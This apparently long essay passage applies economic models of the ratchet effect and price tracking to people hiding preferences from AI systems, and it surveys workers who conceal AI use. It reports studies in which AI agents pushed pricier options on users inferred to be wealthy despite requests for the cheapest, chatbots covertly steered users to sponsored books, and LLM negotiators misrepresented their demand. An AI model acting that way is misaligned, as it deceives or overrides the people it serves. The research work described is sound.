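In the model in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and MacLeod, 1992), competition from other firms for experienced workers protects workers who reveal their ability. Workers then have no reason to hide it, and the firm can use efficient piece rates.

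Suppose a new salesperson turns out to be worth $70,000 a year, when most are worth $50,000. Her employer could raise her targets until she earned only $50,000 for the better work. But if other firms would pay her $70,000, she would leave, so her employer has to let her keep the gains from her better work. The other firms don't need to see her sales record. In *The Ratchet Effect, the Market for Senior Workers, and Intertemporal Commitment*, the ratchet effect disappears even though the first firm shares no information about its workers. The experiment by Charness and colleagues, in which skilled workers stopped hiding their ability once two firms could bid for them, worked the same way.

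This is compatible with Carmichael and MacLeod's result that competition breaks the promise, because the workers are hiding different things. The salesperson is hiding her ability, which she takes with her when she leaves. A machinist who hides that his job is easier than his boss believes would be worth only the ordinary wage in another shop. Kanemoto and MacLeod compare their result with one by Robert Gibbons (1987), who showed that no piece-rate contract is efficient when the firm can't observe how difficult the job is. They suggest that this difference may be why piece rates are common in farm work and sales and less popular in manufacturing. The tree planters who slowed down in Bellemare and Shearer's experiment were hiding how easy the ground was, and no rival would have paid them for that.

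Outside offers also do little for workers in a town with one large employer, or for those whose skills are useful only to their current firm.

### Moving people between jobs

When workers know something about a job that their employer doesn't, transferring them between jobs can make them more willing to reveal it. In *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, Ickes and Samuelson (1987) ask why Soviet enterprises and the US military routinely transferred people, although each transfer wasted skills that were useful only in the old job. They argue that transfers can be worth this loss because workers in highly productive jobs would otherwise disguise how productive those jobs are.

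Suppose a worker discovers that his job allows 140 pieces a day when the target is 100. If he stays and makes 140 a day for a year, his target will rise to 140. If he knows that the company will move him at the end of the year, he can work at full speed, collect the bonus, and leave the harder target to his successor. He then has to spend time learning a new job, so transfers suit work that people pick up quickly. They don't give a worker a reason to stop hiding his own ability, since his record moves with him.

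The evidence that transfers make people willing to reveal what they can do is indirect. Armies have other reasons to move people around. The best-known accounts of managers concealing capacity come from Soviet factories, which also transferred managers, so transfers can't have removed the motive there. Workmates may also object if a departing worker leaves them with a higher target. Group targets also weaken the link between a worker's output and their own later target, but Cardella and Depew found that workers went back to restricting much of their output when they could talk to each other.

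### Something in return

Acquisti and Varian ask why sellers spend so much on tracking customers if customers who think ahead can defeat the tracking. In their basic model, the seller commits to its prices in advance and each customer values the product equally on both visits.

Suppose ten people each visit an online shop twice to rent a film, and a rental costs the shop nothing. Four keen customers value each film at $10, and the other six value it at $5. A fixed price of $10 brings in $80 over the two visits, and a fixed price of $5 brings in $100. A shop that uses purchase history can instead rent two films to each keen customer and one, at $5, to each of the others. But a keen customer who refuses the first film can get the second for $5 and gain $5, so the shop can charge her at most $15 for both. It then earns $90 in total, which is less than it would earn with a fixed price of $5.

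That is halfway between $80 and $100. The result is always halfway, so, as with the fish, no way of using the history beats the better fixed price.

Now suppose the shop can use the first rental to recommend a better second one. The recommended film is worth $15 to the keen customers and still $5 to the rest. If the shop charges everyone $5 on the first visit and recognised customers $15 on the second, it collects $50 and then $60, for a total of $110. It would collect $100 if it sold only to the keen customers, at $10 and then $15, or if it sold to everyone at $5 both times.

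Using the history pays only if two conditions hold. On the first visit, the shop must do better by selling to everyone at the low price than by selling only to the keen. On the second, the reverse must be true. If π is the keen share, V the keen customers' value, v the others' value, and 1 and 2 the visits, then

v₁ > πV₁ and πV₂ > v₂.

In the example, these inequalities are 5 > 4 and 6 > 5. The service has to matter more to the keen customers than to the rest. If the recommendation were worth an extra $5 to everyone, the shop would earn more by selling the second film to all ten at $10.

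A keen customer gains $5 on the first film and nothing on the second. She would also gain $5 by refusing the first and buying the second for $5 without a recommendation, so she is just willing to be recognised, and a discount of a few cents would make her prefer it. But tracking does not necessarily make her better off. She would have gained $15 in total with a fixed price of $5, and nothing with prices of $10 and then $15.

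She can also do better by hiding. If she rents the first film for $5, then opens a new account and rents another as a new customer, she gains $10. To stop this, the shop can ask everyone for $10 on the first visit. On the next visit, it asks $10, with a recommendation, from those who accepted and $5 from those who refused. A new account then gets her only the $10 price. However, once she has accepted, the shop knows she would pay $15 for the recommended film, so it must be able to commit to charging only $10. The scheme fails if the shop can't commit and its customers can easily pose as new ones.

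When many sellers compete, they offer new customers a discount to win their later business. Suppose a film costs every shop $5 to supply, and the service that comes with being recognised is worth an extra $2 to most customers and $4 to the keenest 40%. In Acquisti and Varian's model, shops then charge newcomers $4 and returning customers $6. All of them stay, because another shop's newcomer price is only $2 lower and doesn't include the service.

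A 2003 study by Goolsbee and Chevalier found that Amazon's customers responded much less to price than customers of the rival bookseller Barnes and Noble. Acquisti and Varian cite this as evidence and think Amazon's personal service may be the reason, but habit or a better reputation would produce the same pattern.

### Making it free to hide

If people could erase the record of a purchase at no cost, they would have no reason to refuse a purchase just to hide their preferences. *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?* by Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman (published in 2012 as *Hide and Seek*) adds this option to the fishmonger's two-day problem. The seller can't commit to future prices, and all the buyers think ahead.

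If buyers can't erase their purchase records, the fishmonger charges everyone 0.30 on Monday, then on Tuesday charges 0.60 to those who bought and 0.30 to everyone else. If they can, everyone who bought on Monday erases the record to save 0.30 on Tuesday. The people without a record then include all the keenest customers, so the best price to charge them rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The fishmonger also no longer needs a low Monday price to persuade people to buy, so that price rises to 0.50 too.

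By hiding, the buyers in effect commit the seller to not tracking them, a commitment it couldn't make on its own. The seller earns more than it would by tracking them, and the buyers gain less. Hiding was each buyer's best choice given what the others did, but each buyer who hides raises the anonymous price for the rest. Conitzer and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table applies their formulas to hiding at different costs, on the same scale as the value of a fish.

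| Cost of hiding a purchase | Monday's buyers who hide it | Monday's price | Seller earns, per buyer | Average gain to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 68% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 33% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.29 | None | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 or more | None | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Buyers do best when hiding is just expensive enough that nobody does it. The seller can then charge recognised customers at most 0.29 more than strangers, because a wider gap would make hiding worthwhile.

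Conitzer and colleagues also considered a third-party company that provides anonymity. Their preliminary finding was that it would rather make a deal with the seller and give buyers the service for free.

The argument depends on buyers who think ahead and who all use the tool. Naive buyers would be slightly better off if their purchases left no record. Real people hide much less than the model predicts, and most buyers in Porat's gift-card experiment didn't block the data even though blocking was free. Conitzer and colleagues leave out the value people place on privacy for its own sake and the harm when sensitive records leak.

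### Wants that change

Hiding a purchase is pointless if that purchase doesn't help the seller predict the next one. Mishra (2014), in *Consumer Privacy and Targeted Pricing with Stochastic Valuations*, works out what happens when buyers' preferences tend to last but can change.

Suppose a buyer values a product at either $10 or $5 and has a 70% chance of valuing it the same next time, but can't know in advance whether she will. If a seller learns that she values it at $10 today, it will ask her for $10 next time, because a 70% chance of $10 is worth more than a certain $5. It will ask everyone else for $5. A $10 buyer who refuses today will therefore get the lower price next time, but she gains from it only if she still values the product at $10. That makes refusing worth $3.50 to her on average (70% of the $5 saving), so she will accept any price up to $6.50 today.

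If her wants never changed, refusing would be worth the full $5, and she would turn down any price above $5. At $5 everyone buys and the seller learns nothing. At $6.50 only keen buyers buy, so the seller can tell who they are. Whether the seller wants to charge $6.50 depends on how many keen buyers there are.

The motive to hide can even reverse. If only one person in four has the same value next time, whoever buys today will probably not be keen then, so the seller asks past buyers for $5 and everyone else for $10. A keen buyer would now pay up to $11.25 for something worth $10 to her, because buying gives her a one-in-four chance of saving $5 next time. The farmer in Lemarié and Vergari's model has the same reason to buy early.

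People whose wants change may still have a reason to hide them. In Loginova and Taylor's model, the keenest buyers still refuse, because each privately knows how often they will want the product, and that frequency stays the same. In Mishra's model, everyone who is keen today has the same chance of being keen tomorrow, so buyers have no lasting private information to hide.

### The remedies side by side

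| Remedy | What it changes for the person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A piece rate that the firm keeps | Good work no longer brings a cut | Lancashire spinning and Lincoln Electric, both sheltered from undercutting; rate cuts continued in Fall River |
| Outside offers | A worker who has shown ability can leave if the terms get harder | Skilled workers in the laboratory revealed themselves once two firms could bid (Charness and colleagues) |
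| Moving people between jobs | The harder target falls on a successor | A model, and the practice of Soviet enterprises and the US military (Ickes and Samuelson) |
| Better service for recognised customers | Hiding means going without the service | A model, and Amazon customers' weak response to price, which has other possible causes (Acquisti and Varian) |
| Free hiding | Buying leaves no record, so refusing gains nothing | A model in which buyers end up worse off (Conitzer and colleagues); most buyers in Porat's experiment didn't use the option |
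| Wants that change | Today's purchase has less effect on tomorrow's price | Models only (Mishra; Lemarié and Vergari) |

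## When will people hide preferences from an AI system that learns?

Some of these remedies reduce the harm of being known, and others make hiding more burdensome or pointless. In both cases, a person who thinks ahead hides a preference when the expected future loss from being known exceeds the present burden of hiding it plus the future gain from being known.

In symbols, c is what hiding costs now, and N is the number of later occasions on which the learner could use the information. On each occasion, the learner uses it against the person with probability q, which costs the person L. Being known also improves each occasion by g. Hiding pays when

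N × q × L > c + N × g.

Cardella and Depew's envelope stuffers had a clear incentive to hide how fast they could work. Hiding cost an average worker $1.12, revealing their speed meant a certain loss of $4.46 later, and being known as fast had no benefit.

### An illustration

Suppose a woman buys furniture through a shopping assistant that works for the store. If she doesn't tell it her budget, she has to look through many unsuitable pieces, which she would pay $10 to avoid. If she does tell it, the store has a 50% chance of charging her $15 more on each later purchase, but the assistant will also find what she wants faster, which is worth $5 to her each time.

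Revealing her preferences costs her $7.50 on an average later purchase and brings her $5, a net loss of $2.50. Over four later purchases she loses $10, which is what hiding costs her now. Hiding therefore leaves her better off only if she expects to buy more than four more times.

| Change to the example | Later purchases needed before hiding pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Hiding costs nothing now | 1 |
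| Hiding costs $20 now | 9 |
| The store always uses her budget against her | 2 |
| The store uses it one time in three | Never |
| Being known is worth $8 a purchase to her | Never |
| Each purchase counts 0.9 as much as the one before | 6 |
| Each purchase counts 0.8 as much as the one before | Never |

A long relationship gives her a reason to hide only if her expected loss on each purchase is larger than the benefit. If the store uses her budget one time in three, she loses $5 on average and gains $5 on each purchase, so she may as well be open however long she stays. The machinist on a piece rate was worse off because he gained nothing when his employer found out how fast he could work. AI systems usually offer something in return for information, so the same expected harm should lead to less hiding than it did in factories.

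The loss L is measured against the terms the store gives people whose budgets it doesn't know. As more well-off customers hide their budgets, the price for people with unknown budgets rises, so L shrinks.

She can also apply the condition to each piece of information separately. The store can hardly use the width of her living room against her, so she should reveal that but hide her budget.

### An assistant that works for one person

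If an assistant's only aim is to give a person what they want, L is zero and the person never gains by hiding their preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which the human and the robot share one reward. The shared reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, so neither incentive has to be built in separately.

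In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.52 to the person and a paperclip 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would probably conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

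Her behavior is strategic, and it misleads anyone who reads it as a record of what she would do alone, but it gives the robot a more accurate picture of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from their ordinary behavior to communicate better.

Real assistants may not fit this model even when nobody has told them to serve anyone else. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the emails and profiles of 32 invented users and asked the agents to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programs from a fixed list. Although the requests were identical for rich and poor users, eight of the thirteen models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

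Some richer people would want the better seat, so a gap is not necessarily harmful. But some agents acted on the wealth they had inferred even when the user asked for the cheapest option. A user who meant that request is worse off for being known as rich, although no seller has tried to exploit that knowledge.

### An assistant that also serves a seller, employer or advertiser

An employee whose company's AI assistant records how long each task takes is in much the same position as the machinist. If she uses it to finish a two-hour report in twenty minutes, she may get six reports to write next time. A store's AI assistant is in a similar position to the fishmonger, except that it can ask customers direct questions.

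Advertising is a less clear case. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their past responses to ads. OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see the chats, and that people can turn off the personalization. On those terms, a person whose preferences are known sees more relevant ads. These may tempt them to spend more but don't change the prices they pay, so the condition predicts little hiding.

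In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation in the ChatGPT app with an agent that a business sponsors. Because the business has a stake in the sale, people have more reason to hide their budget from its agent than from ChatGPT itself.

People will hide their preferences only if they notice whom the assistant serves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were designated "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When the researchers warned people and labeled the sponsored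 books, 55.5% still chose one. The experiment measured persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the people who noticed would have said less about their tastes.

When an assistant has a sponsor, volunteering information can be a better defense than hiding it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that favors a product through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsor's mattress is unusually firm but gets hot. The assistant asks the customer how firm a mattress he likes and never mentions heat, which matters more to him. He answers honestly and gets the wrong mattress. He would have done better to bring up heat himself. The paper tests this only with simulated shoppers.

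### One assistant shared by several people

When several people share an assistant, each of them may want to mislead it even if it has no interests of its own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns what several people want by watching them and then acts for the group, for example by maximizing their total benefit or the benefit of whoever is worst off. The paper applies Allan Gibbard's theorem from the 1970s that when a group's decision depends on what its members do, somebody will sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want, unless one person decides or only two outcomes are possible.

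Which way people misrepresent themselves depends on the rule the assistant follows. An assistant that favors whoever seems worse off gives people a reason to hide contentment. Suppose such an assistant has ten hours of help a week to divide between two flatmates, and each hour adds one point to a person's well-being. Ana starts at 8 and Ben at 4, so the assistant gives Ana three hours and Ben seven, and both end at 11. If Ana complains enough to pass for a 4, each gets five hours, and she ends at 13 while Ben ends at 9.

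If stronger preferences have more influence, people exaggerate their preferences instead of hiding them. Suppose two colleagues share an office where an assistant sets the temperature to the average of what they seem to want, within a range of 15 to 25 degrees. One wants 19 and the other wants 23, so honest behavior gives 21. The first can get 19 by acting as if she wanted 15. The second will respond by acting as if he wanted 25, which sets the office to 20. Neither can then get closer to their preferred temperature by acting differently, and the temperature depends on the thermostat's limits, not on what either of them likes.

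In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) work out how a strategic person would mislead a common kind of learning algorithm, and find the same pattern of exaggerated likes and dislikes. Their real example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to make racist comments by sending it extreme messages.

People have less reason to exaggerate when they bear the consequences of their own actions. Suppose three friends each name a film, and an assistant picks the one named most often, breaking ties at random. Two friends have named different films, which the third values at 0.4 and 0.1. She values her favorite, another film, at 0.5. Naming it would produce a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she names her second choice and gets 0.4.

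Suppose the assistant learns from what each friend watches alone beforehand, and she enjoys that film just as much as one watched with the group. Watching her favorite gives her 0.5 plus 0.33, or 0.83, and watching her second choice gives her 0.8 in total, so she chooses honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the share of possible tastes that can lead to a lie from a third to a ninth. An AI system that learns from purchases or viewing should therefore receive less exaggerated data than one that learns from ratings, which people can exaggerate without giving anything up.

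Disagreement with other users can also make people tell an assistant more. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people whose AI representatives settle on the midpoint between their positions. Each representative starts with a guess based on the average person and improves it as its user reveals more. Revealing more takes the user effort. Users in this model can withhold information but can't lie.

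Suppose Alice's ideal evening is 80 on a scale from lively to quiet, the guess for everyone is 50, and each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. If Bob's ideal is 30 and his representative knows it, Alice can cut her loss from 1,600 to 625 by revealing hers. If Bob's ideal is also 80, his representative has already moved the decision halfway from the guess to her ideal, so revealing hers only cuts her loss from 225 to 0. Alice therefore has more reason to rely on Bob's disclosure, and not reveal her own ideal, when they agree.

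The largest shared assistants are the chatbots that companies train on many people's ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard way of training on such ratings ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. A wins six comparisons and B wins seven, so training favors B, although most raters like A best. If two of the three who prefer A falsely mark C as better than B, B wins only five and training favors A. One rater among thousands would rarely change the result, but an organized group might.

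### Eight predictions

The condition and the earlier evidence lead to predictions that an experiment or a company's records could test.

1. People will tell less to an assistant whose owner profits from the answer than to the same assistant working for them. Chilean sales staff seemed to hold back under supervisors who raised goals after good months and to respond normally to bonuses under those who didn't. A test could give two groups the same shopping assistant, tell one that the store runs it, and compare the budgets they state.

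2. Switching on memory between conversations will make people more guarded. Where they can, they will hide who they are instead of what they want, by using a guest session or a second account. The man who bought the *Titus* DVD did this with his cookies, and Porat's participants were less willing to share data after buying than after refusing to buy.

3. Lasting traits, such as income or working speed, will be harder to learn than passing wants, such as a craving for noodles. The support for this is theoretical. In Mishra's model, a buyer gains less by hiding a high value if it may change before the next purchase.

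4. Hiding will increase with the expected length of the relationship and fall off near its end. The tree planters held back more on the ten-day job than on the five-day one, though the crews also differed in size. A subscriber should be more guarded than a one-time customer and should become more open in the month before she leaves.

5. People will hide more from a system that sets their own terms from their own behavior than from one that averages over everybody. Envelope stuffers held back when their own count decided their later rate, but hardly at all when the group's did and they couldn't talk.

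6. Pooled data will become distorted when users can coordinate. Three minutes of conversation made the envelope stuffers hold back again. A delivery company should therefore see its drivers' apparent speeds fall together after a discussion in a group chat, and more so in a depot where drivers know one another.

7. Seeing one's own price or target change will cause more hiding than reading an accurate explanation of the rule. Most warehouse workers missed the incentive to slow down even though the company had explained the new targets, and Porat's notice about prices had little effect on purchases by itself.

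8. People will be more open where they can easily take their work or business elsewhere. Skilled workers in the laboratory revealed themselves every time once two firms could bid for them. But most also did so when two workers competed for each firm, so a researcher has to check that people are free to leave and not merely easy to replace.

These predictions interact. A visible rule should do little to make people hide their preferences from an assistant that shares their aims, and a conflict of interest should have little effect if people don't notice it. An experiment that varied only one of these conditions could therefore find no effect and still be consistent with the theory.

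### Which way the data will lean

The condition predicts that the errors will all lean the same way, so collecting more data would not remove them. A system designed only to expect that people hide preferences could treat the errors as random and collect more data to reduce them.

| What the learner does | How people will appear |
|---|---|
| Charges keen customers more | Poorer, pickier and in less of a hurry than they are |
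| Raises targets after good work | Slower, with harder tasks |
| Helps whoever seems worse off | Less contented |
| Follows the strongest wish | More extreme in their tastes |
| Tries to satisfy one person | More emphatic, in order to be clear |

People with the most to lose from revealing their preferences will distort them the most. A shopper with a small budget wants the store to know it, so his data should be accurate. A rich shopper has a reason to buy as if his budget were small, to get lower prices. The store's records will then make its customers look more alike than they are, with most of the error in the data on rich shoppers.

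This changes if hiding means going without something. Against the fishmonger who expected naive buyers, refusing Monday's fish benefited people with values between about 0.57 and 0.86. Those with higher values wanted the fish too much to refuse it. Telling a chatbot you have a low budget is a much smaller sacrifice than forgoing a purchase, so in that case the richest customers should distort their data the most. They have less reason to do so if the budget they name is so low that the assistant stops showing them the things they want.

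People also have to notice the incentive. Among the warehouse workers who did the online task, only those who scored well on the reflection test slowed down under the complicated rule. The most distorted data should therefore come from people who have a lot to hide and think carefully about how the system works. Large companies that buy through AI systems fit this description better than most individuals.

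### Where the comparison with workers and shoppers is weak

A machinist who works slowly controls nearly everything his employer can learn about his speed, but AI systems can use signals that people don't think of as signals. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), one AI agent bought headphones from another on behalf of an invented consumer. The buyer's instructions described the consumer's life but gave no budget. A third AI system read the conversation and estimated the most that the consumer would pay. On average, its estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the true maximum, and it still rose by 93 cents after the researchers removed references to the consumer's job, lifestyle and finances. The agent revealed the budget by how it shopped, for example by hesitating over a $40 difference in price.

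When the researchers instead gave the agent the exact budget and told it to keep the number secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar. So a person who describes herself but leaves out her budget may reveal more than one who states it and asks the agent to keep it private.

Hiding can also backfire. In the experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues, blocking the agents' access to financial details nearly eliminated the gap between rich and poor users on flights. But blocking employment details raised GPT-5.5's gap on insurance from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the remaining clues. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a wider gap on flights when it could open only two emails than when it could read the whole inbox ($175 versus $91), because it nearly always chose the two about money.

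Hiding a preference is worth less if it works only some of the time. In the furniture example, if the store finds out the customer's budget half the time anyway, she needs more than eight later purchases, instead of more than four, to justify hiding it. People who realize this may give up on hiding, and their openness would then be weak evidence that they trust the system.

The condition also assumes that people can estimate how a learner will use what it finds out. Taylor's machinists knew what to expect because they had seen rates cut before. Someone who planned a wedding with ChatGPT in 2025 could not have known that OpenAI would use past chats to choose ads in 2026. Nobody can reliably estimate q or L for a use that doesn't exist yet. People may ignore such risks, or they may avoid the system altogether, as some participants did in Erlei and colleagues' experiment when the odds of a data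 leak were vague. Neither response would follow the pattern in the table of examples, where hiding depends on the size of the loss.

Finally, a person's own AI agent may notice incentives that the person misses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supplies, and only the buyer was told whether its demand was high or low. Buyers with high demand had a reason to pose as buyers with low demand. Another model read the buyers' messages and private reasoning and estimated that the average rate of such posing per negotiation was 13.8% for high-demand buyers and 1.3% for low-demand ones. The overall rate was 11.1% among the most capable models and 4.5% among the least capable.

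If people delegate their shopping to agents like these, sellers will face more sophisticated behavior than the evidence on human shoppers suggests. According to Patel and colleagues' formula, using purchase history in the fishmonger's two-day problem stops being profitable once more than about 37% of buyers think ahead. Better agents could push a market past that point even if the customers themselves understood no more than before. The agents could also hide preferences that their users would have been happy to reveal.

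## What have people done so far with AI systems that learn about them?

Most of the evidence comes from offices, where the employer is the learner and workers can hide how much AI helps them with their work. Surveys and news reports from 2025 and 2026 describe a lot of concealment. Some of it may be the ratchet effect, but people also hide things because they are embarrassed, their company bans the tool, or they dislike being watched.

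It also matters what a worker hides. Taylor's machinist hid how fast he could work. An employee who uses a chatbot to finish a report in a third of the usual time, but doesn't mention the chatbot, still shows her employer how fast she worked, which invites a higher target. She protects herself from the ratchet only if she also hides the time she saved.

### Hiding the time saved

In *The question behind AI panic*, Trattner (2026) applies Taylor's account of slow work to the office. He imagines an employee whose boss praises a report that took her an hour with AI instead of an afternoon. If she mentions the AI, she may get better assignments or a promotion, but her boss may also wonder whether one person could do the work of her team of three. Trattner uses AI for budgets and meeting minutes at the Norwegian research center he leads, and he notes that he could lose the saved hours in a later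 budget review.

His argument depends on employers responding to such gains with harder terms, and there is some evidence that they do. CIO Dive reports that in a survey of 2,000 workers by WalkMe, a software company, more than half said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time. However, this doesn't show whether bosses raise targets for workers who have revealed a gain or expect more from everybody because AI is in the news. If everyone's target rises anyway, a worker gains nothing by hiding her own savings.

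Many workers have little saved time to hide. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a university survey of 38,375 American adults. Among the workers surveyed, 55% don't use AI for work even once a month, and 33% say it saves them at least an hour a week. The 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. The motive to hide saved time should therefore be strongest in a small group, and a study that averages over all workers could easily miss it.

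Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, reports a survey of 6,000 people in the US, the UK and Australia who work mostly on computers in *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). Among those who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 38% play down its help to their manager and 36% hide how much it helps them. These people have the most reason to fear a higher target, but Glean's summary doesn't give their reasons.

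The wording of the question makes a large difference to how many people appear to hide their AI use. *The AI Workplace Audit* (Kurtuy, 2026) reports a survey of 858 American AI users for a company that makes résumé software. In it, 21.6% said their manager had no idea how much they used AI, but only 1% said they were actively hiding it. Another 7.6% said they had lied when a manager asked, and 17.4% said nobody had ever asked. The report's headline was that nearly one in four workers is hiding their AI use.

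In the same survey, 47% of AI users said they had finished work early with AI and spent the rest of their paid hours on personal activities without telling their employer. Among people who use AI several times a day, the figure was two-thirds. This is the survey's closest office equivalent of the slow shift. Employers can't see that the work now takes less time, so they have no reason to raise the targets.

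But anyone who likes free time would do the same. Only 9.3% of the AI users said they were anxious that AI would replace them, so that fear could explain at most a fifth of the group that finished early, even if every anxious user was in it. Some of the others may have expected their manager to fill the spare hours with more work, which would be a true ratchet motive, but Kurtuy gives no figures on that.

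### Other reasons to keep quiet

In surveys that ask why people hide their AI use, fear of losing one's job is a common reason but not the dominant one. In a survey by the software company Ivanti, reported by Fortune (2025), nearly a third of workers kept their AI use secret from their employer. The most common reason was wanting a secret advantage over their peers (36%), and 30% feared losing their job. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports a marketing agency's survey in which the same share, 30%, feared losing their job, and people also worried about seeming lazy, dishonest or less competent.

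Workers may fear losing their jobs for different reasons. A worker may expect her employer to discover that AI can do her work, which resembles the ratchet effect. She may also expect to be punished for breaking a rule, or for seeming unable to do the work without help. Rule-breaking is widespread. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools that their company has banned.

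*Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026) describes staff who keep their prompting methods private to protect their edge over colleagues. This doesn't fit the ratchet effect either, because colleagues don't set their targets.

BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes a survey in which 48% of workers aged 18 to 28 kept their AI use quiet, mostly because they feared that others would judge them or think they were cutting corners. A similar share of workers of all ages kept quiet, but the older ones mostly said they saw no need to mention it, which isn't a strategic reason.

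All of these surveys rely on people's own admissions. Software vendors and marketing firms paid for most of them, and striking figures get vendors into the news. But respondents may underreport what they do. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, cites a study by Ling and colleagues which found that people underreport their use of AI even in a university survey, where little is at stake.

The share of workers who admit passing off AI-generated work as their own has also fallen in WalkMe's survey, from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If workers hid this mainly because they feared higher targets, we might have expected the hiding to grow as AI saved them more time. But using AI may have become so ordinary that fewer people think of it as passing something off.

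### What happens when an evaluator can see AI use

An experiment can separate these motives better than a survey. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. The job paid $10 for about half an hour, and 30% of the workers, chosen with the help of a personnel specialist's ratings, would get an offer to repeat it for $20.

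Almog told a control group that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. Almog told other workers that the specialist would also see how often they changed an answer after seeing the recommendation. Everyone knew the specialist had instructions to pick those who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
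| How often workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible relied on AI 14% less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. They spent two seconds longer on each initial answer, but those answers were no better. They also didn't become more selective about when to accept the AI's recommendations.

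This was not the ratchet effect, because the job had no target that good work could raise, and being accurate could only improve a worker's prospects. To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their profile would emphasize effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above average, more than twice as many chose confidence. They seem to have worried that changing their answers made them look unsure of themselves.

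Almog tried to reassure a third group by telling them that the specialist knew all the candidates had a strong record, but this group also cut back on using AI.

The workers' fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate others and paid them based on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They still marked people down for using AI. Accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

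Even so, hiding probably backfired. For every three recommendations they turned down, the workers got nearly two fewer answers right. If the specialist rated people as the returning workers did, each worker lost more by being less accurate than they gained by seeming independent. This calculation is rough because the specialist may have weighted accuracy and independence differently.

Atlassian, which makes workplace software, found a similar penalty. It showed 961 American office workers identical pieces of writing and told some of them that AI had helped. Those readers rated the author as lazier, less principled and less worth recommending.

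Almog also cites a 2025 study by Houeix that is closer to the ratchet effect. Taxi businesses in Senegal were slower to adopt digital payments because the payments left records that others could see. Almog attributes this to the records being used to enforce contracts. With a digital record of each fare, a taxi's owner can see what the driver earns.

### When the boss rewards AI use

Some employers now want to see more AI use, and their staff respond by exaggerating rather than hiding it. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees lie about how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are* describes the same pressure and cites a survey in which a third of workers said using AI can take as long as doing the task the old way. In WalkMe's 2026 survey,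 28.3% of workers admitted to pretending to know AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier.

This is strategic revelation too, and whether employees exaggerate or hide something depends on what the employer does with the information. An employee whose company praises AI skills and also cuts teams that finish early has reason to exaggerate her skills and hide her spare hours. If her manager asks, she may therefore overstate both how useful AI is and how long her work takes.

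Trattner suggests giving people a reason to share what they have learned, and describes one attempt. On October 2, 2026, Norway's government and eight employer and union organizations signed an agreement that the gains from AI should benefit workers as well as businesses. The agreement runs through 2029, but it is only a statement of intent and doesn't guarantee anyone a share of the savings. Unions may still be able to hold employers to it, since 52.6% of Norwegian employees belong to one, compared with 10% in the United States.

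### Employers that record staff to train AI

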